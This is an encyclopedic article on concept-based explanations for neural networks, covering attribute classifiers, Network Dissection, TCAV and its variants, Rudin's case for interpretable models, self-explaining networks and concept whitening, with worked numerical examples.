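# Concept-Based Explanations and Concept Bottleneck Models

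## Background: concepts, networks and the attribute classifiers of 2009 to 2017

Concept-based explanation methods describe the behaviour of a neural network through properties people can name, such as "striped", "has hooves" or, in an X-ray image, "bone spur". Some analyse a network that has already been trained. Others build the named properties into the network, so that it must predict them before it gives its answer. Both are meant to help people such as doctors and engineers check a network's output. This is otherwise difficult because a modern image classifier computes its output from millions of numbers, none with a meaning fixed in advance.

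Before concept-based explanations, the most common explanations were heat maps, which colour the pixels that most affected a prediction. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowing where a network responds may not be enough to tell what it responds to. For example, a heat map that highlights a bird's head doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the beak's shape or its colour.

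### Layers, scores and how to read a result

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum (often setting negative values to zero) and passes the new list on. For an image, the first list holds the pixel values. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and each position in that list is a unit. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images in the 2010s, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every place in the image, so its output is a grid of values that roughly maps where the unit is active.

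The last layer gives one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. If the gradient of the "zebra" logit with respect to some activation is 2, then raising that activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the network's error with respect to them. Many explanation methods keep the trained weights fixed and use gradients to measure how a class score changes with the pixels or the activations.

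A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the input list, $w$ holds one weight for each entry and $b$ is a constant, and it outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the score grows as the input moves along it. If the entries of $h$ have names, a person can read the weights. For example, weights of +3 on "striped" and −2 on "lives in water" partly describe a zebra. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts the score into a probability.

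Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. It can also be high for a classifier that misses every rare case. If 5% of photographs contain stripes, a classifier that always answers "no stripes" is 95% accurate. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't have this problem. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5, as does always answering "no stripes".

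### Two aims and four kinds of concept

A post hoc explanation explains an already trained network without changing it. A network that is interpretable by design is structured from the start to make its reasoning readable. Outside the concept literature, "interpretable by design" usually refers to small models such as decision trees. Within it, as Poeta and colleagues note, the phrase also covers deep networks in which a layer represents concepts explicitly. These networks are only partly readable, because how they get from pixels to concepts remains opaque. The best-known example is the concept bottleneck model of 2020, which predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found two papers on such models from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

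In its narrow sense a concept is a property that people can name and recognise in an input. Poeta and colleagues use the word more broadly, for four different things:

- a symbolic concept, which is a named attribute that people define beforehand, such as "has a beak", and which usually requires labelled examples;
- an unsupervised concept basis, which is a group of similar inputs that an algorithm finds in the activations (later methods often look for a direction instead), and which may or may not match anything people have a word for;
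- a prototype, which is a training example or a piece of one, such as a particular hooked beak, stored in the network for comparison with new inputs;
- a textual concept, which is a phrase such as "a bird with bright feathers", taken from a description of the class, often one written by a language model, and turned into a list of numbers.

The oldest work in the field used named attributes only.

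### Recognising animals from a table of attributes

In 2009 an image classifier could recognise only the classes for which it had training photographs. In *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals without any training photographs of them, a task now known as zero-shot learning. They used descriptions of the animals instead. A person who has never seen an okapi can pick one out after hearing that it has hooves and striped legs, and a computer might do the same if it could detect hooves and stripes.

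The Animals with Attributes dataset contains 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Its attributes come from a 1991 psychology paper by Osherson and colleagues, according to the dataset's own page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009). A table in that paper records how strongly people associate each of 85 attributes with each of the 50 animals. Forty of the animals were used for training and the other ten for testing.

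The method, direct attribute prediction, trains one classifier per attribute on photographs of the forty training animals. Given a new photograph $x$, the 85 classifiers each output a probability, and the method picks the test animal whose row in the table fits those probabilities best:

$$f(x) = \underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of attributes, $a_m^c$ is the value (present or absent) of attribute $m$ for animal $c$ in the table, $p(a_m^c \mid x)$ is the probability of that value according to the attribute classifier, and $p(a_m^c)$ is how common the value is among the training animals. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if every animal has one fixed row of attributes, the test animals are equally likely, and the attributes are independent.

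Take two of the animals held out for testing, the leopard and the pig, and three attributes, with invented numbers for a photograph of a leopard half hidden in grass:

| | Spots | Hooves | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the attribute classifier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of training animals with the attribute | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Leopard | yes | no | yes |
| Pig | no | yes | yes |

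For the leopard the product is (0.3/0.1) × (0.5/0.6) × (0.9/0.75) = 3.0. For the pig it is (0.7/0.9) × (0.5/0.4) × (0.9/0.75) = 1.17, so the answer is "leopard". Both animals have tails, so that factor cannot separate them. Without the division, the pig would score higher, 0.315 to 0.135, because the spots classifier gave only 0.3. But spots are rare among the training animals, and 0.3 is three times the usual rate.

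The method was right 40.5% of the time on the ten test animals, according to Gao's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, compared with 10% for guessing. A variant that first estimates which training animal the photograph resembles, then reads the attributes off that animal's row, reached 27.8%. An ordinary classifier reached 65.9%, but it was trained on photographs of the test animals, which the method replaced with a table of common knowledge.

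Two weaknesses of this design recur throughout the later literature. The first is that the formula treats attributes as independent, an assumption that *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) calls generally incorrect. If the example above included three more attributes that nearly always accompany hooves, each with the same numbers as "hooves", the pig would win by 2.28 to 1.74, although the photograph contains no new evidence.

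The other weakness lies in the labels. The table describes kinds of animal, and no one labelled the individual photographs. Every leopard photograph therefore counts as an example of "spots", including one that shows only a face in the dark. Labelling this way saved a great deal of labour. The dataset's successor kept the practice, and *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) also trains its attribute detectors on class descriptions to save labour. But a classifier trained this way can succeed by learning what leopards look like in general. Some of the properties that Lampert and colleagues had in mind, such as the part of the world an animal lives in, are not visible in a photograph, so a classifier can only predict them from something correlated with them.

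### Faces, objects and the wheel that meant metal

Kumar and colleagues applied attributes to faces in the same period, with properties such as "wears eyeglasses". One use was face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Attributes help here because two photographs of one face can differ in almost every pixel and still share most attributes. More generally, Turakhia and Parikh (2013) observed that people and machines can use attributes to communicate with each other, because machines can detect them and people can understand them.

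In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) mainly wanted to build a system that could describe objects. It would call an unfamiliar animal "hairy and four-legged" where others could only answer "unknown", and it would mention if an aeroplane was missing a wing. Unlike Lampert and colleagues, they labelled individual objects. Paid workers marked 64 attributes for roughly 12,000 objects of 20 kinds. The team then collected pictures of 12 further kinds, including centaurs and carriages, to test whether the attribute classifiers worked on them too. Two workers gave the same label 84.1% of the time, which suggests that even attributes such as "has wood" require judgement.

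The attribute classifiers averaged an ROC AUC of 0.834 on the kinds of object in their training data. Given only written lists of attributes for the 12 new kinds, the system identified them correctly 32.5% of the time, about as often as when it was trained on eight photographs of each. It was correct in 68.2% of its reports that an expected part was missing and in 47.3% of its reports of an unexpected attribute. In one error of the second type, it mistook a bicycle's handlebars for "horns".

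Even when Farhadi and colleagues gave a simple classifier the true attribute values, with no image recognition involved, it named the object correctly only 74% of the time. Cats and dogs, for instance, can share every attribute on the list. In later terms, the 64 attributes were an incomplete concept set, because they lacked some of the information needed to tell the classes apart. The team then added 1,000 unnamed attributes, each a random division of the data, such as cats against dogs by texture. With these included, a linear classifier on predicted attributes reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for one on the raw image features. With only the named attributes, the ones a person could read, it reached between 54.6% and 56.1%.

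They also found that a classifier named for one property can detect another. Nearly all the wheels in their training pictures sat among metal surfaces, so a "wheel" classifier could do well by detecting metal, but would then fail on a wooden carriage. The true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in the training collection and only 0.17 in the new one, yet the outputs of the two classifiers still had a correlation of 0.56 on the new pictures. Farhadi and colleagues therefore selected image features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, did the same within buses, trains and so on, and trained the wheel classifier only on those features. Metal is present in both groups in each comparison, so it does not help to separate them. The correlation between the outputs fell to 0.28, and accuracy on the new kinds of object rose from 25.2% to the 32.5% given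 above. But 0.28 is still well above 0.17, and the method needs labels for individual objects, which the animal table does not supply.

### Why the readable middle step disappeared

These systems used hand-designed histograms of colour, texture and edges as image features. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet contest, whose training set had 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. It learned its own features from images labelled only by class. *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery* describes such networks, trained in one go from raw pixels to labels, as the dominant approach for nearly all visual recognition.

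Attributes had little to offer against this. They needed extra annotation, and the list was never complete. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, also criticize the two-stage method for training its classifiers to predict attributes when the goal is to predict the class, since the errors these classifiers make may be ones that lead to the wrong class.

Even for unseen classes, where some description is unavoidable, newer methods stopped predicting each attribute separately. They kept the attribute table but learned a single score for how well an image fits a class's row. Using the same deep network features for both methods, Xian and colleagues measured 57.1% accuracy for direct attribute prediction on the original ten test animals and 78.6% for attribute label embedding, one of the single-score methods. Both figures were inflated because six of the ten "unseen" animals,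 including the leopard and the pig, were ImageNet classes, so the network that supplied the features had already trained on them. On ten new test animals outside ImageNet, the two methods scored 44.1% and 59.9%. The gap shrank from 21.5 points to 15.8 but stayed wide, and the more accurate method no longer produced a list of predicted attributes to inspect.

Researchers kept using the attribute datasets after they had moved on from the attribute classifiers. The most important for later work is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird and 312 attributes. The species look alike, so the attributes describe fine details. Slides from Akata's doctoral work list attributes of this kind for two hummingbirds, which are both small with a dagger-shaped bill but differ in features such as the colour of the underparts. In the comparison by Xian and colleagues,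 direct attribute prediction reached 37.5% accuracy on fifty unseen CUB species, and the best of the other methods reached about 55%. When researchers returned to networks that predict named concepts, CUB was one of the few collections that already had the labels.

### Network Dissection

Networks trained from pixels to labels have no layer of named attributes, but they might learn something similar without being trained to. Researchers had noticed single units that seemed to respond to lamps or bicycle wheels. The evidence came mostly from people looking at pictures, until *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a measurement.

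They merged several labelled image collections into one, Broden, in which labels for objects, parts, materials and colours mark the exact pixels they apply to, while labels for scenes and textures cover whole images. They then ran every image through a trained network and recorded the activation map of each unit. For each unit $k$ they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, and enlarged the map to the size of the image. The region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$, is where the unit is strongly active in image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the match between unit and concept is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

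$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If a unit is active on 50 pixels, lamps cover 60 and the two regions share 20, the unit's score for lamps is 20/(50 + 60 − 20), or 0.22. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept when its score exceeded 0.04, and summarized each layer by how many different concepts had a detector. This requirement is low, since two regions of equal size meet it when they share about 8% of their area. It is low partly because the 0.5% threshold keeps the active region small, so even a perfectly placed unit cannot cover a concept that fills much of the picture. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

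Bau and colleagues tested the labels on units that people had found interpretable, asking raters whether each label described the image patches that activated its unit most. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the lowest layer they accepted 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having few colour and texture terms. Colour and texture detectors dominated the lower layers, while object and part detectors appeared higher up. The detectors also varied with the training task. Networks trained on places had more detectors than networks trained on objects, and a network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost none for colour.

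Bau and colleagues' main finding was that training had lined up some concepts with single units, and that this alignment was independent of how well the network classified. Szegedy and colleagues had reported earlier that a random mixture of units is as easy to interpret as a single unit, which would make naming units pointless. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer's 256 activations, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it exactly, so the network's outputs stay the same. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

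Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units, which a search through single units will miss. The method can also find only concepts that are labelled in Broden. The overlap measure does not use the class scores, so a unit may match lamps closely even if the network's prediction of "bedroom" does not depend on it.

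## 2017 and 2018: testing a trained network for a named concept

Network Dissection did not examine class scores and could find only concepts labelled in Broden. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a post hoc method without these limits, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept by supplying example pictures, sometimes as few as thirty. TCAV then measures whether a class score rises when the network's activations shift towards those examples.

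Kim and colleagues presented TCAV mainly as an alternative to heat maps. A heat map covers only one picture, so if the ears are bright in one cat picture and dim in another, a person has to check many more maps to judge how much ears matter for "cat" in general. Users also cannot choose which concept a map is about. Adebayo and colleagues had found that some maps looked similar for a trained network and for one with random weights, which raised doubts about whether the maps reflected the network at all.

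### From example pictures to a score

To test whether "zebra" predictions depend on stripes, the user collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the side with the striped pictures. In practice it is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length one.

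The next step uses the rest of the network. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations at layer $l$ for input $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that turns those activations into the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

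The right-hand side is the gradient of the logit multiplied entry by entry with the CAV and summed. This gives one number per input. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs, $X_k$, for which that number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in } X_k}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the classifier for "striped" has weights (3, 4). Their length is 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as $2a_1 + a_2 - a_1 a_2$. Its gradient is then $(2 - a_2,\ 1 - a_1)$, and four zebra photographs might give these values:

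| Photograph | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| C | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| D | (3, 3) | (−1, −2) | −2.2 |

For photograph A, a step of 0.1 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.06. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. But the average sensitivity is −0.1, because the drop for photograph D outweighs the three rises. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this choice, and several later methods changed it.

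### Random concepts and the significance test

A linear classifier returns a boundary whatever its training pictures show, so even a "concept" made of random pictures gets a CAV. The classifier may fit those pictures perfectly, because in a layer with 1,000 activations, a flat boundary can separate almost any sixty pictures into two groups of thirty.

One safeguard is to check the classifier's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that this accuracy shows whether the layer's activations carry the concept, while the TCAV score shows whether the prediction uses it.

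Kim and colleagues added a significance test for the TCAV score. They trained the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random pictures, and computed a score for each run. A meaningless direction should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it, so a t-test checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score was not statistically significant.

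With 500 runs and scores that vary by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5, so a statistically significant concept can still matter very little. The test also can't separate stripes from anything else the striped pictures share, such as grassland. Schnoor and colleagues show that scores for weak concepts can change a great deal when someone repeats the analysis.

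### Stripes, aprons and captions

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. In many tests they used relative CAVs, which come from training a linear classifier to separate one concept from related ones instead of from random pictures. A high score for "striped" then means that stripes raise the zebra logit compared with, say, dots and zigzags.

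Many results were unsurprising. Stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dog sleds. "Arms" was the most important concept for dumbbells in a test that used thirty search-engine pictures per concept. This matched an earlier observation that images generated to activate a dumbbell unit showed an arm holding the weight. Other results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and pictures of people of one race were highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", although the networks' labels included neither gender nor race.

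These findings agreed with common sense or with earlier suspicions, but nobody knew independently what the networks relied on. This matters because a CAV can capture more than the concept it is named for. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The CAV reflected what the example pictures of CEOs had in common, including the suits.

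They therefore built a case in which the answer was roughly known. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to recognise the object, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions, which would stay high only if the network was using the object. For cabs, all four networks used the object, and the TCAV score for the object was high in all four. For cucumbers, the networks used the object more as the captions became less reliable, and the score rose too.

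Printed captions are much easier to isolate than the signs a doctor looks for. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, ran a harder version of the test. They trained 16 classifiers on photographs of skin, each to detect one known feature, such as visible blood vessels, and matched the training pictures so that other features would not predict the label. TCAV ranked the right feature first consistently enough to pass their rule for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed on all four vision transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks of 2017. The ready-made TCAV in the software library Captum failed on all three classifiers they tried. They identified the right feature for all 16 by changing the pictures with a generative model and observing the classifier's output, although another network,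 not doctors, had supplied the feature labels.

Kim and colleagues also used the captioned pictures to test heat maps on people. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each looked at heat maps from one of two networks and rated how important the object and the caption were to that network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against using these heat maps to judge whether the object or the caption mattered more to a network. But the workers never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have read those better.

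The last experiment used a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted to make the network give that sign less weight. TCAV offers no way to do this, because it only measures how sensitive a network is to a concept.

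### Graded concepts

TCAV treats a concept as either present or absent in each example, which suits "striped" better than "large". Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size and irregularity of the cell nuclei, both matters of degree. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a linear regression, which doesn't need random pictures. They measured a quantity in each example image, such as the average area of the nuclei, and looked for the direction in the activations along which it increases most. The sensitivity is again a derivative along the direction, but of the network's predicted probability of a tumour.

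They also replaced the TCAV score with

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measured quantity that the regression accounts for, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. A badly fitted direction therefore scores close to zero, and the sign shows which way the concept pushes the prediction. In the zebra example above, $Br$ would be slightly negative where the TCAV score was 0.75.

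Graziani and colleagues tested six measures on a network that was 92% accurate at separating tumour from normal breast tissue. Higher texture contrast within the nuclei pushed the prediction towards "tumour" (TCAV 0.75, $Br$ 0.25). Higher texture correlation, meaning that neighbouring pixels are more alike, pushed it strongly towards "normal" (TCAV 0.1, $Br$ −1). The advantage of $Br$ over TCAV was clearest for the Euler coefficient, which depends on the number of holes in a shape. The regression could hardly predict this coefficient from the activations, so the direction it found was close to random, but the TCAV score still passed the significance test while $Br$ didn't.

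However, $Br$ only partly addresses the criticism that TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities. If every sensitivity were ten times larger, $\hat{\mu}/\hat{\sigma}$ would stay the same, so $Br$ reflects the consistency of effects more than their size.

### Concepts without a single direction

A layer might place tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so a linear final layer can recognise each animal. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the same four animals to argue that a network may encode a concept well without representing it as a direction, since nothing in its training requires one.

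They represent the concept by a region instead. A classifier with a curved boundary marks where concept examples are denser than other examples in the activation space, and the region can consist of several separate patches. They fitted both kinds of classifier to networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and the CUB birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it. The curved boundaries were more accurate on new examples, especially in the later layers.

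Because a region has no single direction to move along, Crabbé and van der Schaar also needed a new score. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region. Its correlation with the share of the class that has the concept, according to human annotation, was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

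This comparison favours TCAR because it estimates how common a concept is within a class, which TCAV was not designed to do. TCAR also leaves out the class score. If a network encoded wing colour and then ignored it, TCAR would still be high for any species with wings of that colour. TCAR therefore can't show whether the network uses a concept to predict a class, a limitation of Network Dissection that TCAV had removed.

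Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example has a similar problem. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it, and found that its activations separated the five official cancer grades with 90 to 100% accuracy. They interpreted this as the network rediscovering the grading system, but doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs. The experiment also used a flat boundary, so it doesn't demonstrate a need for regions either.

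### Beyond images, and current use

TCAV requires only a layer with activations and a set of examples, so it can be applied to data other than images. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied it to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They defined some concepts using segments that experts had labelled, such as epileptic discharges, and others by estimating which brain region was unusually active in a four-second window. They trained each CAV against 50 random sets. Because the TCAV scores clearly weren't normally distributed, they replaced the t-test with a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

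In a network that detects seizures, two kinds of epileptic discharge had high scores at nearly every layer. In a network that distinguishes left from right fist movements, activity in the right motor cortex had significantly positive scores for "left fist" at all five layers tested, as expected, since the right motor cortex controls the left side of the body. Activity in the primary visual cortex had no significant effect. Madsen and colleagues had chosen their definition of regional activity partly because it showed left-right differences in the same movement data, so the anatomical result is not fully independent evidence.

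Plain TCAV gave a wrong answer when Yang and Mahony (2026), in *TPCAV*, tested networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The protein CTCF binds at a known sequence pattern, yet in one network TCAV indicated that the pattern lowered the predicted binding. Several activations responded to the pattern, some raising the prediction and others lowering it. The linear classifier can use any of these to recognise the pattern, so the CAV can point the wrong way. When Yang and Mahony converted the activations into uncorrelated combinations before computing the CAV, the sign was correct for every protein they tested.

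Schnoor and colleagues still count CAVs among the most popular concept-based techniques, though people now often compute them differently. *ConEx* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activations of other examples from those of the concept examples instead of training a classifier. Researchers also still study concept activation regions. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) fits them to two vision-language models, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Regression concept vectors are harder to find in recent work. Even in pathology, the field they came from, the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives TCAV as its example of a post hoc concept method.

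Medical researchers still use TCAV. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that classifies gut images as normal or abnormal. The concept "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. These scores were almost inevitable because every abnormal image in the test set contained a polyp and no normal one did. Of the five gastroenterologists who saw the scores, three liked them and two didn't. One of the five thought they contained too little information.

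## 2018 to 2021: networks built to explain themselves

TCAV could show that the eye-disease network gave one sign too much weight, but it could not help the doctor reduce that weight. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that for decisions such as bail or diagnosis, people should build models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

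Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that consist of a second, simpler model trained to imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. Even when the outputs match, the two models may have computed them in different ways. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race, because age and criminal history correlate with race.

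This argument applies less directly to TCAV, which takes its gradients from the network itself rather than from a model that imitates it. But Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical. A TCAV score is similarly incomplete, since a high score for "striped" doesn't show what else the network used.

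Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth at least for data whose columns already have a meaning. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

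Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. Because data are finite, this set is often large, and a large, varied set probably includes a simple model. This doesn't guarantee that an accurate, readable model exists for a given task, and Rudin accepts that finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time.

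Images are the hard case for her argument because a single pixel means nothing on its own and, as she acknowledges, deep networks have a large advantage there. As evidence that her approach could work for images too, she cited a network from her own group that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. Other researchers were trying different designs, the simplest of which start from a weighted sum.

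### Sums with readable terms

A linear classifier is readable because each named input has one fixed weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the sum but replaced the inputs with learned concepts and let the weights vary from one input to the next:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

One network computes $h_i(x)$, the strength of concept $i$ in the input $x$. Another, usually larger, computes the weight $\theta_i(x)$. The explanation of a prediction is the list of $k$ strengths and weights, so $k$ has to be small.

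With no further constraint, the formula achieves little, because the network that computes the weights can be as complicated as any other. Suppose there is one input $x$, the concept is $x$ itself, and the weight network also outputs $x$. Then $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the explanation gives a weight of 3, but the score actually rises at a rate of 6, because the weight changes along with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty:

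$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_x^h(x) \rVert$$

$J_x^h$ is the table of rates at which each concept changes with each input. The second term is the gradient that $f$ would have if the weights were constants, so the penalty is zero when the network behaves like a linear model near $x$. In the example, the penalty is $|6 - 3| = 3$. Training minimizes the classification error plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the explanations more stable.

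The network learns the concepts without labels. A further penalty encourages them to preserve enough information for a second network to rebuild the input, and another favours using few concepts at a time. The user then sees the training images that activate each concept most. For handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens. For small colour photographs, the concepts were mainly dominant colours and patterns, and the network once misclassified a deer as a ship, apparently because a blue background counted against "deer". These are not concepts in the narrow sense, because the user has to guess what the examples have in common.

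On the digits, accuracy was 99.1% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. On the COMPAS data, it was 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. The explanations also changed less under small changes to the input than those of existing post hoc methods, partly because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained their network for stability and the other methods had no such training.

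Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, restricted the sum much more. Each input feature has its own small network, which sees nothing else. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the output as the sum of these networks and a constant:

$$f(x) = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

A person can plot each $f_i$ as a curve and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. Agarwal and colleagues found these models more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best earlier additive models.

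Such a sum cannot express an effect that depends on a combination of inputs. In the earlier example of concept regions, tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The scores of the two striped animals add up to $2\beta + f_1(1) + f_2(1) + f_1(-1) + f_2(-1)$, and so do the scores of the two plain ones. The model therefore cannot give both striped animals a positive score and both plain ones a negative score, whatever the curves look like. A self-explaining network can do this because its weight for the first input may depend on the second.

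Neural additive models count as concept-based only when their inputs are concepts. A curve for the brightness of one pixel is not a useful explanation. If another network first converts a photograph into values for "wing colour" and "bill length", an additive model can compute the label from those values, and its curves show how the label depends on each concept.

### Giving each concept its own axis

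In Network Dissection, a random rotation of a layer's activations removed most of the match between units and concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, instead choose a rotation that creates the match. They replace a batch normalization layer, a common component that rescales each activation, with one that also removes the correlations between activations. In outline, for activations $a$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the new layer computes

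$$z = Q^{\top} \Sigma^{-1/2} (a - \mu)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the whitening step, gives every axis a variance of 1 and removes correlations between axes. The rotation $Q$ preserves both properties, so training can adjust it until pictures of striped things have high values on the first axis, pictures of hooves on the second, and so on. Without whitening, a high value for stripes might partly reflect a correlated property such as grassland.

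They report that the layer can go anywhere in a network without reducing its accuracy, and that it shows more clearly how a concept develops from layer to layer. But it constrains the network only loosely. If a layer has 512 axes and the user supplies ten concepts, the next layer can still use the other 502 axes, which have no names. Real concepts are also often correlated, as "wheel" and "metallic" were in the 2009 object collection, and two uncorrelated axes can't both reproduce such labels exactly.

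### Classifying birds by comparing parts

The stored-example network that Rudin cited is ProtoPNet, which she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). It explains a prediction as a birdwatcher might, by matching part of the picture to a similar part of a known bird. It needs labels only for whole images.

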